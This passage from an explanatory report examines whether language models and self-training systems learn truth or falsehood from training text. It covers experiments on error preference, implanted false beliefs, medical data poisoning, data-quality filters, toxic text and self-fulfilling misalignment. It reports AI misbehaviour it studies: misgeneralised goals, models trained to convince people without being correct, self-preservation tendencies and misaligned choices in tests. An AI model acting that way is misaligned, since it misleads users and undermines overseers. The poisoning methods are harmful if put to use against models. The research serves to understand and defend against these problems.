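| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models preferred the correct solution over random errors, but by nine points rather than the 37 that the usual comparison suggests. On a second set of problems from a different program, a model of that size preferred the correct solution in almost the same share of cases, 59.4%.

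The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they prefer errors, because a small model also gives probability to solutions it has never seen, and all of that probability counts against the correct one. Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without errors, where the correct solution's share should be 100%. It was 99.7% with 86 million parameters but only 64.1% with 3.5 million. On the second set of problems, which has about half as many possible errors per problem, the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12 million parameters.

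None of the models preferred correct solutions to wrong ones that followed a single false rule. The shares in the last column are a little below 50% because the wrong solutions are slightly shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter texts higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%.

A likely reason is that training rewards a model for learning whatever makes text predictable. The false rule predicts the wrong solutions as accurately as the true rule predicts the correct ones, so a model gains equally from learning either, whereas no rule predicts the random errors.

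Krestnikov also tested false statements in ordinary prose. He copied 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made consistent substitutions in the copies, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favored the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons. They showed no sign of favoring true text, although he did not fully control for length.

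### When errors outnumber the truth

True and false statements aren't equally common on the web, so it matters what a model learns when false ones outnumber true ones. Krestnikov trained an 86-million-parameter model on four random errors for every correct solution. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would have been correct 20% of the time, but this one was correct 36% of the time.

With a single false rule, the model favored the more common kind of solution. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90% of them. He ran this test only on his smallest model, but a single false rule gives just one wrong answer per problem, so the bias in the usual comparison doesn't affect the result.

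A language model that doesn't favor true statements can still get most answers right if the errors in its training text are scattered. Suppose 40 of 100 pages give the correct date for a battle, and the other 60 give 30 different wrong dates, two pages each. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct date a probability of 40% and each wrong date 2%, so it will always be right if it answers with the most probable date. If all 60 pages gave the same wrong date, it would answer with that date instead. Truth discovery also relies on errors being scattered.

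Krestnikov's models behaved roughly this way when he had them write out solutions. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors, and 35.5% after training with a false rule. Scattered mistakes on the web are therefore less dangerous to a self-improving system than the argument from volume implies, while organized lies and widely copied myths are more dangerous.

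### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The word "compression" in the paper's title refers to Krestnikov's argument that models prefer whichever set of answers compresses better. His later experiments failed to support this explanation. A model that predicts text well could also be used to compress it, because predictable text takes less space to store. The true rules of algebra are compact, while every random error has to be stored separately. If Krestnikov's argument were right, the advantage of correct answers should grow as the false system gets more complicated.

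His main evidence came from replacing the single false rule with several and picking one at random for each problem. The correct solution won 47% of comparisons with one rule, 79% with two, and 90% with ten. But more rules also mean more possible wrong answers, so the model divides the same probability among more of them. The correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two, and 38.7% with ten.

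Another experiment failed in the same way. Krestnikov used a false rule that adds a number from a stored table to the result of a multiplication, and he lengthened the table to make the rule more complicated. The correct solution's share rose from 55.6% with one stored number to 71.8% with 64 when it was compared only with the one wrong solution in the text, but it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when it was compared with all the wrong solutions the rule could have produced.

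In the revised paper, he therefore withdraws three claims: that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that models actively favor coherent errors, and that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors. The apparent preference for coherent errors was an effect of length. The first version gave a much more hopeful picture of training.

The table experiment also produced an exception to Krestnikov's main result. A table with one stored number is a single false rule, so models should have favored neither the false solution nor the correct one. Instead, they favored the correct solution, which had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception, so it remains unclear which coherent falsehoods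 a model will resist.

A false rule may be harder to learn when it conflicts with correct mathematics nearby. One of his smaller tests fits this idea. He made problems solved with a false rule depend on checks from other areas of mathematics. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution then won 60.5% of comparisons, up from 51.4% without the checks. However, he did not measure the share, and the same kind of comparison had misled him before.

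### Whether larger models do better

Krestnikov repeated the main test using models with a more modern design and up to 3.08 billion parameters, on problems that were not in their training data. He also added wrong answers that look varied but follow a hidden pattern. His program uses the last digit of a number in the problem to choose one of ten stored numbers, then adds it to a product. The table gives the share of the correct solution, where about 50% is neutral.

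| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Varied errors with a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

A sevenfold increase in size made almost no difference. When the errors had a pattern that the models could learn, the correct solution fell below its neutral share. When the pattern depended on all the numbers in the problem and the models failed to learn it, the correct solution's share stayed at 53% to 56%, similar to the result with random errors. This suggests that how predictable the errors are matters more than how varied they look.

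The figures below 50% may only mean that the models had become less sure of their arithmetic, not that they had come to prefer the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still got nearly twice as much probability as the wrong answer that followed the pattern.

Krestnikov worked alone, and his largest model is less than a twentieth the size of the Llama model that learned the instruction to bake cakes at 450°F. He trained each model above a billion parameters only twice per condition, on less than one full pass through the text. An older design with 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2% against random errors, so the preference may depend partly on the design. He released his code and results, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

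The paper is still good evidence that predicting text doesn't automatically favor the truth. But Krestnikov removed most of the clues that ordinary text contains. His correct and incorrect solutions have the same format, and nothing indicates who wrote them.

### Guessing what kind of writer is speaking

In web text, a model can use clues about the writer, as in the example of government sites and travel blogs that name different capitals for Australia. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood this way, without anyone labeling the text.

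Sources that are usually right have other things in common. They may write formally, for example, and accept many of the same facts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model groups such sources into a type, which they call a persona. When the model gets a question, it infers from the wording which persona is likely to answer and continues in that style.

If so, it should be possible to predict whether an answer will be true before the model writes it. The researchers gave the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and recorded its internal activity while it read them. A simple classifier used only this activity to predict whether the answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

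They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to most of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The test questions concerned unrelated facts, so the training could not have taught it the answers. An automated judge rated 39% of Alpaca's answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Training on truthful answers to about a fifth of the questions produced the full improvement, which suggests that Alpaca was drawing on something it had already learned in pretraining.

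Some of the improvement may come from the test itself, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and a model can do well by learning to answer "no" more often. On a different set of misconceptions, human judges found that truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training had a clear effect, lowering the score to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads from one subject to another is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

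Joshi and colleagues tested where a persona comes from by training a tiny model on equations written by imaginary authors. Each operation had a true and a false meaning. If an operation's true meaning was addition, for example, the true answer for 3 and 2 was 5, and the false answer might be 1. In some training texts, certain authors were right at least 80% of the time about every operation, and the others were right at most 20% of the time. In the comparison texts, each author was right about different operations, so no group was truthful in general.

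The researchers then added new authors who used only some of the operations in the training text. If that text also included a group of truthful authors, the model gave more probability to true answers on the other operations when the new author had been more truthful on the operations in the training text. Without such a group, the results varied widely. A model can therefore use an author's reliability in one subject to predict it in another, but only if authors in its training text who are reliable in one subject tend to be reliable in others.

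This explains how a model could do better on the web than in Krestnikov's experiment, where it had no authors to tell apart. But a persona is a set of features that often accompany truth, and a liar could mislead a model by copying many of them. Krestnikov cites earlier research in which models facing conflicting claims tended to follow the more formal text. The bixonimania papers looked like medical research, apart from their jokes, and a model that relied on style would have given them more weight than a correct forum answer.

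### Learning which source to trust

A model could also learn that a source is reliable and then learn more from that source's later text. The model would then be discounting during training, and no one would need to give it a list of trusted sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

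Researchers took a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string such as "xyz". The text also included statements identifying the person behind each string, such as that xyz is Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two markers, which stood for a reliable source and an unreliable one. Statements from the reliable source always matched the questions and answers, so if one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers would say that xyz was a queen. Statements from the unreliable source never matched.

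Next, the model trained on statements from both sources about new people, this time without questions or answers. Only the markers indicated which statements to believe. The researchers then asked about the new people, and the model answered more questions correctly about those the reliable source had identified. For example, it was more likely to say that someone was a scientist if the reliable source had identified that person as Marie Curie.

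Nobody programmed this behavior, and both markers started as meaningless strings. The first stage of training changed what the model learned from the second stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn.

The effect also shows that a model can predict a sentence well without believing it. The model predicted both sources' statements about equally well, with almost the same loss, but it relied more on one source when answering questions. A training program that measured only the loss would not have detected this difference.

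The effect was small but statistically clear. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, so it could matter more in current ones. It was also stronger when the markers were a better guide to reliability. The effect disappeared when a statement gave the person's name before the string, so it depends on how the fact is written.

One result is hard to explain by trust alone. The researchers included a third marker that the model had never seen before. When they asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on statements with the new marker than on those from the reliable source, and they could not explain why. When the model trained on everything at once, it did better on statements from the reliable source.

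The experiment's training text also included the questions and answers, so the model could learn which sources were right. On the web, a model can learn only whether a source agrees with other text. If most pages repeat a myth about mirrors, a page that repeats it will help the model predict the others, but a page that correctly denies it will not. A model that learned to trust sources in this way could trust the source of a popular error, as truth discovery does when many websites copy the same mistake.

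Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on false documents. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The source made no difference to how strongly the model believed the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

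The two results don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first showed their model that one source was always right and the other always wrong. Slocum and colleagues did not teach their model how reliable the people named in the documents were, and the documents all agreed with each other. A source's reputation matters most when sources disagree. It is still discouraging that a model trained on a great deal of text about real institutions gave their names no extra weight.

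### Which false facts a model resists

A model's existing knowledge might also protect it from learning new falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues tested this with 24 false claims of varying plausibility. The most plausible were about events after the model's training had ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. Others were about earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join a new league in 2022. The set also included technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and violations of basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

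The model treated most of these as true, but it was sometimes inconsistent about the last group. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when the researchers showed it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong.

Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave each false fact when it had to choose between that fact and the truth. On most tests, this predicted fairly well how strongly the model would believe the fact after training. They also asked the model beforehand to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings predicted belief less well. A system that decided what to check by asking itself how plausible each claim sounded would therefore miss some of the falsehoods it was most likely to absorb.

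These beliefs also affected answers to questions that did not mention them. The model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote a program for a smart oven. The belief also influenced its advice about safety in commercial bakeries and its estimates of how much a bakery should budget to maintain equipment. A false belief about gravity changed another model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

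A person who acted on such answers might discover the mistake, but the models could not use an oven or a telescope to check them. They adjusted their other answers to fit the false belief, which made it harder to find by looking for contradictions.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs that a model represents an implanted falsehood differently from real knowledge. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. It mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The only clear exceptions were implanted facts that violated basic science.

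A stricter test gave a more hopeful result. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained classifiers to find the false ones, testing each classifier on a fact it had not seen. The classifiers caught most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training ended and three of the five about earlier events.

So a model can contain a trace of the difference without using it. The classifiers may have detected the unusual wording of the false documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, rather than anything like doubt. Training such a classifier also requires someone to know the correct answers for some facts. A self-improving system could perhaps use one to choose which beliefs to check, but nobody in this study gave a model that ability.

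Existing knowledge therefore protects a model least on the topics it would go to the web to learn about. A system that already knows a good deal of physics will resist a false law of gravity, but it knows much less that could contradict a false report about last week's events, a little-known person or, as with bixonimania, a new disease.

### False medical claims in training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic mixture of true and false text by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset and examining the resulting models. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2025), a US government website on patient safety, even a small amount of misinformation could make the models dangerous to patients.

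The study shows that a large amount of accurate text is not enough protection, although the researchers simulated the attack and did not show that anyone has carried it out on a model in use. There may be thousands of reliable pages about a common illness to outweigh a false one, but only a few about a rare drug. False pages can then make up a large part of what the model reads about the drug, even if they are a tiny part of everything it reads.

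Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who worked on the study, told his employer, the New York hospital system NYU Langone, that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data." Developers could try to remove false claims before training, but they would first have to recognize them. Ordinary tests of medical knowledge may not reveal that a model has learned false claims. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade article about the study, calls for stricter checks than the usual benchmarks.

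Alber and colleagues propose checking what a model writes against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This counts as verification if people built the database from evidence other than the text the model learned from. The method doesn't rely on the model to re-examine what it has learned, which the implanted-fact experiments suggest it would do badly.

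The database would presumably contain no entry for bixonimania, so a checker could warn that nothing supports the diagnosis. But the checker would give the same warning about a real disease that doctors first described last month.

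## Filters that choose training text, and what they do with toxic material

A database can catch false medical claims in a model's answers, but only after the model has learned them. Developers can act earlier by choosing the text a model trains on, and they now use language models to help. Meta did this for Llama 3 and Microsoft for Phi-3, so existing models already help select the training text for later ones. Whether this selection checks for truth depends on the criteria developers give the model.

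### How a language model graded the web

The best-documented example is FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that scored well for educational value. Grading all 15 trillion tokens with a large model would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues had a large model grade a sample and a small one learn to imitate it:

1. Llama 3 70B read 460,000 random pages and gave each a score from 0 to 5 for its educational value.
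2. The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these grades and used the other 50,000 to test it.
3. The classifier scored every page in FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours on H100 chips.
4. The researchers dropped every page with a score below 3.

This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset built from FineWeb.

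To measure the filter's effect, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. The filter raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. After 38 billion tokens, the model trained on filtered text matched the MMLU score that a model trained on the next best public dataset reached after 300 billion.

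Checking FineWeb's claims one by one with ClaimCheck would take about 1.5 million times as long as grading the text with this filter.

### What the grades measure

Grading was so cheap because the instructions don't require checking whether a page is true. A page earns points for covering school subjects, introducing key concepts, being coherent, having a clear style and reasoning in detail. Llama may still mark down a page that it recognizes as nonsense, but a clear baking lesson with exercises could meet every criterion even if it wrongly gave the oven temperature as 450°F. The bixonimania papers might have failed, but mainly because the instructions favor material for schoolchildren over technical writing. A nurse's correct forum post could also fail because it rambles.

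The small classifier has even less basis for judging a page. It has about 110 million parameters, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and learns whichever features of a page tend to go with a high grade from Llama.

The benchmark scores are a weak test of truth, since a model trained on a corpus full of false science would presumably do badly on science exams. But the benchmarks cover only what examiners ask about, and a filter can raise the scores just by keeping more text that resembles a textbook.

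In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much style matters by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages to read like Wikipedia. They told the model to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the rewritten pages passed the threshold of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or less (the paper's abstract gives 7%). Two similar classifiers from Nvidia let through 5% and 7%.

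Some of the problem comes from the large model that supplies the grades. Students graded 100 pages using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

This experiment shows that style can get a page past the filter, but it didn't use pages known to be false. A direct test would compare the filter's scores for true and false versions of the same text, such as Krestnikov's Wikipedia paragraphs with and without swapped place names. The swaps don't change the style, so a filter of this kind should give both versions nearly the same score.

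### Filters that do ask about accuracy

Many newer pipelines measure much the same things as FineWeb-Edu. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reuses FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores pages on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any page that falls short on one of them, which reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *MiniCPM4* (2025) chose example texts for its classifier on the principle that good text is text that improves a model's performance. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that one project had trained separate quality classifiers for 20 languages by October 2026.

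The grading criteria of a few pipelines do mention truth. The grading instructions in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* describe good pages as factually accurate and put misinformation in the lowest band. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores factual accuracy separately. Its developers scored 322 million documents and kept only those above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure.

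This is an improvement, but the model still scores each page without looking anything up. The score can catch a claim that contradicts what the model learned in training, but for a new disease it mostly reflects how the report is written. The median is also an odd cut-off for accuracy, because the rule drops half the pages even if 95% are accurate and keeps many false ones if only 20% are. A document's score is the average of its 512-token chunks, so a long and otherwise accurate page can pass the filter with a false passage in it.

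Filtering for quality may also matter less as companies spend more on training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which FineWeb comes, and on five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions did better when computing was limited, but the unfiltered text beat all five once the models were large enough and had trained long enough. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped. The researchers estimate that leaving the whole archive unfiltered would become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ calculations, about 2,000 times the largest current training runs.

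They measured how well the models predicted other text, which is weak evidence of whether the models learned anything false. As an important exception, they say that a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will probably learn it, however large the model is, but they consider such text rare. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, they found 12 to 16 supporting pages for every contradicting one, and in world religions no page contradicted the answer.

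Mohri and colleagues call this a very brief study. It also covers only subjects with settled answers, not new diseases or little-known people.

### Toxic text and false text

Many pipelines also try to remove toxic text, such as insults, threats and slurs. Penedo and colleagues note that C4, an older web corpus, leaves out any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". This crude filter removes racist rants, but also articles about the history of a slur.

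Text is often toxic or false but not both, although the argument from self-correction treats the two as one problem. Even a perfect fact-checker would find no error in "Get out of my country", because it is a demand and so neither true nor false. It would also find no error in a post that gives a stranger's home address so that others can harass her, if the address is correct. The bixonimania papers, on the other hand, were false but polite.

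So a system that rejects abuse needs a reason other than wanting to be right. It might care about the people abuse hurts, or its developers might have trained it to avoid such language. A system with no such aim could recognize abuse as easily as a person does and still produce it whenever it was useful.

### Whether intelligence sees through prejudice

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A very skilled system could use its abilities to make paperclips or count grains of sand. The commenter who expected a brilliant machine to outgrow racism assumed instead that intelligence brings better values with it.

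Prejudice usually combines false beliefs with a hostile attitude. Suppose a man believes immigrants commit most of the burglaries in his town, and doesn't care what happens to them. Police records could correct his belief, and an intelligent system that needed to predict burglaries would have reason to check the records. But no record can show that he ought to care about immigrants. A system might know that every claim in a racist pamphlet is false and still write a more persuasive one, if its goal were to win votes for a racist party.

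Unfair treatment doesn't always require a false belief either. Suppose members of one group repay loans slightly less often on average. A lender interested only in profit may turn down reliable members of that group, because finding out who is reliable costs more than the extra loans would earn. Alby13's argument from inefficiency fails here because removing the bias would reduce the lender's profit.

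Existing systems show on a small scale that an AI can be skilled without having the intended aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still find its way around, but it had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers any more correct.

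The best reply to Bostrom is that his thesis is true but concerns only what is possible, not what is likely. People justify most prejudice with factual claims, and little of it may remain without them. A machine also has no tribe or social position to defend. Human writing contains arguments against racism as well as racism, so a model trained on it could easily acquire the goal of treating people fairly.

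This reply makes the commenter's hope more plausible, but the result depends on what the system learned to care about, so an equally intelligent system with other aims would not produce it. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that anyone who reasons well enough will recognize moral truths and want to act on them. Bostrom answers that even if they are right, a system could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being good at that kind of reasoning. A self-improving system would not necessarily acquire that skill by getting better at tasks.

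### Models that trained on 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that including some toxic text in a model's training data can make its toxicity easier to control later, so filtering out all abuse may not be the best way to keep a model from producing it.

Their explanation starts with how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and moving the activity along that direction makes the output more or less toxic. A model has more concepts than independent directions, so some have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a concept is by how closely its direction lines up with the nearest other one:

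$$\text{entanglement}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity is entangled with anger, for example, suppressing one will damage the other. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training text were more entangled, and giving the model more examples of them reduced the entanglement.

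The researchers then trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of clean text from C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%. As that share rose, the models became better at recognizing toxic statements. A classifier applied to their internal activity also detected toxicity more accurately, though only by about one percentage point on average.

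Finally, they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the resulting text from 0 to 100.

| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
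| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but any of these treatments made it less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text, while strong steering damaged it considerably. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one.

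Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks worked 38.5% of the time on the model trained on 4chan data and 46% of the time on the one trained without it. With only 200 prompts, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The experiment used one small model and one forum, and the benefit depends on someone treating the model afterward. Without that treatment, users get the extra toxicity and no advantage. A self-improving system that trained on abuse would likewise benefit only if it or its developers then suppressed the abuse. The researchers leave open whether the result applies to other unwanted material, such as dishonest text.

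Some evidence also favors filtering. In the untreated models, toxicity generally rose with the share of 4chan text. Filtering also works well for keeping knowledge out of a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which strict filtering left models ignorant of specific technical subjects. This makes filtering better suited to instructions for making a weapon, which a model doesn't need to know to behave well, than to abuse, because a model may need to recognize insults.

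Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that attach a toxicity rating to each piece of training text and then ask the model for non-toxic writing. The earlier methods lowered the toxicity score to 22.0 and 19.0 on the test in the table, but hardly improved on the clean model on a second test.

### Stories about dangerous AI

Some text that is neither abusive nor false may still affect a model's behavior. The web contains many novels, films and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. In the forum post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a model trained on such text may become more likely to behave that way. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system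 is one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended.

A story may influence a language model's behavior even if the model can identify it as fiction. When someone tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it has to predict how an AI assistant would behave, and many of its examples come from stories. Even if the model can identify HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as fictional, HAL could still influence what it does next.

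Something similar has happened by accident. A commenter called eggsyntax pointed to Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which describes an early model version that sometimes repeated details from a research paper about misaligned AI. The model referred to "Jones Foods", a company the researchers had invented for their experiment, as if the company had been involved in its training.

Other commenters doubted that the effect matters much. Bronson Schoen looked at an analysis of which training texts most influenced a model's tendency toward self-preservation. The most influential was a script about HAL, but the next was a story about a man facing a snake in a desert. Deleting stories about AI would therefore leave plenty of text from which a model could learn self-preservation.

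Raemon expected the effect to matter for early systems but fade once an AI could improve itself many times over, because a very capable system would think of deception on its own. He also wanted such systems to know how AI can go wrong so that they could help prevent it. TurnTrout replied that the hypothesis is about what a model tends to do, and that learning about deception doesn't by itself make a model deceive. Daniel Kokotajlo worried that people would use the idea to blame those who write about the risks. In response, TurnTrout added a note that developers should change how they train AI and that people should keep discussing the risks.

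Tice and colleagues ran the main test of the hypothesis by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For one version, they removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the corpus. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved either badly or well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each model then answered thousands of questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The questions came in two sets, and the added documents covered the situations in only one of them.

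| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose misaligned actions less often, as the hypothesis predicts. Adding more bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to other situations. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text did. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so the model learned about the harmful option and the refusal together.

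*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had raised two objections to earlier evidence of this kind. First, researchers in the experiment it discusses added the documents in a separate stage after pretraining, where the documents have more influence than they would among trillions of other tokens. Second, ordinary further training removed most of the effect.

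Tice and colleagues answer part of this by mixing their documents into pretraining. The effect of the good examples also lasted through further training like that of a commercial chatbot. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

In the main experiment, the model that had read the bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one after the further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the bad behavior easier to train away, as 4chan text did for toxicity. In other versions of the experiment, the harm from the examples lasted.

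These results come from small models choosing between two written options, where guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, so it may partly reflect weak understanding. Because the added documents mixed fiction with articles and papers, the experiment can't show how much harm a recognizable story does by itself.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a way to keep text about bad behavior in the training data while limiting its influence. A model trains on documents in which AI systems misbehave only after an invented marker and behave normally without it. If the model later trains on harmful material, such as risky advice, the bad behavior it picks up should appear only when the marker is present. A related idea is to use a special marker for a well-behaved AI. In the discussion of TurnTrout's post, aggliu had worried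 that anything that pushed the model into acting as the opposite of that character might bring out all the bad behavior at once.

Checking facts would not solve this problem. A system that discarded only falsehoods would keep an accurate report that an AI system deceived its testers, and that report could influence a model just as a novel could. The problem could also return after developers had fixed it. When Tice and colleagues trained their finished models further on harmless material, the models drifted back toward their earlier rates of misaligned choices. A self-improving system would continue training after its developers had finished, so it might undo some of their work without reading anything false or abusive.

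## Self-training systems and the checkers they depend on

A system that keeps training after its developers have finished needs a supply of new lessons. Some recent systems generate their own, and others make them from web pages. Both kinds need a checker to determine which lessons and answers are acceptable. The checker can be a program, a set of reference answers, a person or another model, and what the system learns to treat as true depends heavily on it.

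### A model that checks its answers by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a language model that learns from programming puzzles it invents itself. The training loop works like this:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier puzzles, then writes a new program and an input for it.
2. The system runs the program in Python, a programming language. It throws the puzzle out if the program crashes, uses a dangerous package, or gives different outputs on two runs.
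3. The model gets the puzzle back with a part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and the model earns a reward if it is right.
5. The model also earns a reward for inventing the puzzle. This is zero if its attempts to solve the puzzle always succeed or always fail, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate, so puzzles that it solves only occasionally earn the most.

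For example, if the program doubles every number in a list and sorts the result, Python returns 2, 6 for the input 3, 1. If the model predicts 6, 2, it gets no reward, regardless of how much probability it gave that answer.

The researchers supplied only one puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged. A coding version of Qwen2.5-7B that trained this way improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on standard coding and math tests. Its math average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practiced only on code. The best earlier model in the comparison averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 examples that people had selected. Larger models gained more, 13.2 points at 14 billion parameters compared with 5.7 at 3 billion. (The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.)

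This is some of the best evidence for the argument from self-correction. Python rejects the model's wrong answers, however many it produces. But the model reads nothing from the web during this training, so it has no opportunity to correct a false claim about a disease or a cake.

### A model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a method that trains a model to rewrite new information as training text for itself. They compare this to a student who turns a lecture into notes before an exam. In their main experiment on learning facts, the loop had four steps:

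1. Qwen2.5-7B read a short passage and wrote five sets of notes, each listing things that follow from the passage.
2. For each set, a training program finetuned a copy of the model on the notes.
3. Each copy answered questions about the passage without seeing it, and the researchers' program compared its answers with reference answers.
4. The program picked the notes that had raised the score most and trained the original model to write more notes like them.

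The model went through this twice, with 50 passages each time. The researchers then tested it on new passages, one at a time and 200 together:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
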